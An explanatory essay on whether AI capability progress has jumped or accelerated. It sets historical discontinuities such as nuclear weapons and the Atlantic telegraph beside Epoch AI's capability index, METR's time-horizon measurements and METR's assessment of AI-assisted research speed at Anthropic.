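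*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends had at least one. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. But they were rare, at about one per thousand years for each trend, or about a 1% chance per decade.

Neither the 32% nor the 1% applies directly to a new technology. The researchers chose trends that people already suspected of jumping, so an ordinary trend probably has fewer jumps. But most of the jumps they found happened after 1800, so an average that includes many earlier centuries with few jumps may understate the current rate. Better records and faster progress could both explain why they found more jumps in the later period.

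### Atomic bombs and the Atlantic telegraph

In the thousand or so years before 1945, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The earlier improvement was two doublings and the jump to nuclear weapons was about 11, so the jump would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It attributes the jump mainly to the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the threshold for a chain reaction.

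Explosive power per dollar shows no such jump. TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 2014 dollars. An additional early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 if the whole cost of the wartime project is divided among the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to the atomic bomb, because the price of TNT doesn't include the rest of an ordinary bomb. A US plan from 2013 works out at about $400 a ton, so the large savings came later. Cost per ton is also not all that matters in war, since a single aircraft carrying an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

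The second example is the telegraph cable laid across the Atlantic in 1858. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts (2015) calculates that, for a message of 140 characters, the cable's gain in speed equalled 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate.

At the same speed, a 1,400-word message would have taken nine or ten days, and a ship was quicker for anything longer. The cable was therefore very useful to a merchant who needed one price from London, but not to someone sending a long report. It also failed after about a month, and a working replacement took another eight years. AI Impacts found no jump equal to even ten years of progress in telecommunications performance, a measure that combines how much information a system can carry and how far it can carry it.

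### Why narrow measures jump more

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to make the crossing. By the time their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. The first flight therefore added years of gains in aircraft speed to the transatlantic speed record all at once. Someone who tracked aircraft speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

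Other jumps happen because someone pursues one feature at the expense of others. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, a jump equal to around 400 years of growth at the earlier rate. But it never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years. The size of the jump depends on the assumed trend. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and measured against that trend, the jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years.

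Individual features jumped much more often than broader measures in the AI Impacts data. Grace counts an average of two large jumps per trend for the 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, compared with 0.3 per trend for the other 22. The six trends that came closest to measuring how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Six is a small sample, and the researchers had to judge which trends belonged in each group. Still, the pattern makes sense if overall performance depends on many parts that don't all improve together.

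AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives another possible reason. People try hardest to improve the features they care about most, and when many small improvements exist, they find them steadily. A neglected feature can stay far below what is possible until someone takes an interest in it.

Jumps in single features can still be useful warnings. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for instance, researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any known material. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect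 progress to be faster than before.

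## Whether AI scores have jumped

A jump and a lasting change of pace can look identical at first. Suppose a score rises from 100 to 110 to 120 in successive years and then reaches 145. If it reaches 155 the year after, it jumped once and returned to its old pace. If it reaches 170, its pace has increased. Researchers can't tell the two apart from one high score, which may also be a measurement error, so they need results from several later models.

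### The 2024 acceleration on the ECI

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had the highest ECI yet when released, and compared a single straight line through their scores with two lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

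A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using standard measures of fit that penalise extra parameters. The bent line scored better on both measures, though on one the odds in its favour were only about 6 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 80 to 90% of cases. The size and date of the acceleration are less well supported than the acceleration itself, because their 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

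That analysis did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did, by comparing eight kinds of curve on four series. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated this. The procedure tests how well each curve forecasts, which is a harder test than fitting past data.

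Three of the series had sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two lines described them best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so these series show both a jump and a faster pace. However, several smooth curves forecast nearly as well, so the data can't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

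The fourth series, WeirdML V2, rose steadily. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests developers have not trained their models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three series mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

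Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The 6 is lower than the earlier figure of 8.3 partly because this series starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, an unusually strong model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The top score therefore stayed flat for about the first year of the series, which lowers the estimated rate for the older models.

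### The time horizon trend

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of later results, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Epoch AI found a smaller change, a 40% acceleration in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

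The choice of starting point explains some of the difference. These doubling times use METR's original measurements for four models:

| Period | Rise in time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 9 seconds to 5.4 minutes | 6.5 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.4 to 19 minutes | 8.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 19 to 289 minutes | 4.3 months |

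Progress on this measure was also slow after GPT-4. The latest pace is about twice that of the slow period, but only one and a half times that of the years before the slow period. This pace is also uncertain, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over 20, limits that would give doubling times of 6.7 and 2.8 months respectively.

### Did newer tests create the acceleration?

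Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence if the same flaw affects both. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that one flaw may affect both, because tests of reasoning became common at about the same time as reasoning models did.

From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and problems with several steps. If models' reasoning steadily improves by 15 points a year and their other abilities by 5, an index that gives reasoning a weight of 20% rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 80%, the index rises by 13 points a year, nearly twice as fast, although neither ability is improving any faster than before.

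The time horizon could similarly appear to grow faster even if ability rises steadily. METR's easiest tasks are very short software actions, and most of the others are longer projects. A longer project is roughly a chain of short actions, so the chance of success rises more steeply with ability. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit adds 1 to the log-odds of success on short tasks but 2 on long ones. An analysis that assumes 1.5 for both would estimate a gain of 0.67 units a year while models were mastering the short tasks, and 1.33 afterwards.

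Lewis offers several pieces of evidence:

- Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models of similar ability more sharply. Their slopes in the ECI formula are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without Epoch AI's penalty on extreme values.
- WeirdML, which shows no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope.
- The mathematics index, whose slopes differ less, seems to bend less than the ECI.
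- Progress on METR's tasks speeds up once models complete about 25% of them, which is where the short actions give way to longer projects.
- Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes *lowers* its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. This odd result makes sense if METR's method fits one curve to two sets of tasks with different slopes.

Lewis calls the case for the ECI "far from conclusive". The ECI formula gives each benchmark its own slope, so it may already allow for the sharper tests. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp only because most of the models tested on them are recent and score near the maximum. Lewis looked up some missing release dates himself, and his cut-off at 2024 was arbitrary. Commenters on the essay did not rebut the argument, and one wrote that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with him.

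Changes in the tests are a better explanation for the steeper slope than for the initial jump. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month without such reasoning, scored 135.2. Year-to-year changes in the tests can't explain a gap between models released in the same month. The mix of tests could still exaggerate the gap if it favours reasoning.

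### How to settle the question

The most direct check would be to recalculate the index using the same benchmarks for the whole period. Researchers could do this once with only benchmarks from before 2024 and once with only newer ones, running old models on the newer benchmarks where necessary. If the acceleration appeared both times, the changing mix of tests could not be its main cause.

Lewis did not try this, because sparser data could hide a real acceleration. Researchers could control for that effect by also removing the same number of benchmarks at random, many times, to see how often the acceleration still appears. They could also simulate models that improve at a constant rate, using the same benchmarks and the same gaps in the data, and count how often Epoch AI's method finds a false speed-up of 1.85 times or more.

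METR could run a simpler check on the time horizon by fitting separate slopes to the short actions and the longer projects. If the acceleration disappeared, Lewis would be right about that series.

### The largest gains of 2026

The biggest recent gains on the ECI came in late 2024, not in 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and compares each new record with the gain that the trend implied for the time since the last one, at 6 points a year for 2024 and 14 for 2026:

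| Model | Released | Gain over previous best | Gain implied by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The two models from 2024 together jumped about a year and a half ahead of the trend, by the formula AI Impacts used for past technologies. The gain from GPT-5.5 Pro was only about a month ahead, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

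The time horizon and the ECI ranked two models released on the same day in February 2026 in opposite orders. METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about six and a half for GPT-5.3 Codex, but Claude scored slightly lower on the ECI, at 155.0 compared with 156.2. The time horizon, on which Claude led, has a very wide interval. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Claude Opus 4.5 by both measures, gaining 5 points on the ECI.

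A much clearer jump occurred in the discovery of software vulnerabilities. By Epoch AI's count, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, over 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced in April that this model could find such flaws by itself. The ECI shows no comparable jump that spring. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using the model before its public release, so part of the spike may come from organisations disclosing a backlog of flaws at once. Even so, a jump in disclosures but not in the ECI is what one would expect if a particular skill passed a threshold while average ability rose steadily.

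AI companies' combined revenue has also accelerated. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and combined growth can accelerate even if each company grows at a constant rate. If one company starts with 90% of sales and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

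Fable 5.2's large lead on freelance projects is harder to place, because the ECI data end before its release.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a second acceleration comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that earlier period came after the 2024 acceleration, so the pace would have doubled after already increasing.

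Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

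Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 1.7 times as fast. The best score from any developer rose by about 15 points a year up to October 2025 and 18 afterwards, 1.2 times as fast. These results are slightly lower than METR's, and they depend on the end date. No model released by mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5, and including those two months reduces the later rates to about 18 points a year for Anthropic and 14 for all developers, which leaves no acceleration for developers as a whole.

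The cause is much harder to check than the speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train models, did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

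Anthropic had earlier been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR read the unpublished version of the risk report behind that statement and calculated from its figures a 1.97-fold speed-up on one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

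Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubled overall progress, it must have increased the amount of work researchers get done by much more than a factor of two. Suppose larger training runs and better methods each contribute one unit of progress a year. If training runs still contribute one unit, methods must contribute three to double the total from two to four. If progress in methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, it is proportional to √(work × computing power). Tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work.

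Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. That agreement is weak support, since METR found in earlier research that developers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them.

The assessment does not show that the acceleration will continue. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as a reason to expect runaway improvement soon. But a one-off gain from adding AI workers could also explain a single year of faster progress. If the pace rose again in 2027 without faster growth in computing power, that would be better evidence that the progress is self-reinforcing.

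### Did growth in training compute slow down?

In 2023 Vinding forecast that training compute for the largest models would grow more and more slowly, as it seemingly had since about 2018. He cited an estimate that computing costs would exceed US GDP after 2026 if compute kept growing at its average rate since 2012.

Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations for GPT-3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. On these estimates, growth in training compute slowed only slightly, from 4.5 times a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 3.9 times a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Even this slowdown is uncertain, because if GPT-4 used as little compute as the bottom of its 90% interval, growth sped up from 3.2 to 5.9 times a year. The slowdown was large among OpenAI's main models. GPT-5, released two and a half years after GPT-4, used only about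 three times as much training compute.

Vinding was right that the rate since 2012 could not last. But he also expected that within a few years, shortages of computing power, memory and training data would slow progress in what large models can do, and on the ECI progress sped up. GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 with that modest increase in training compute, so better methods must have contributed a great deal. In a separate study of the inputs needed to continue the trend until 2030, Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined, including computing power, electricity and data.
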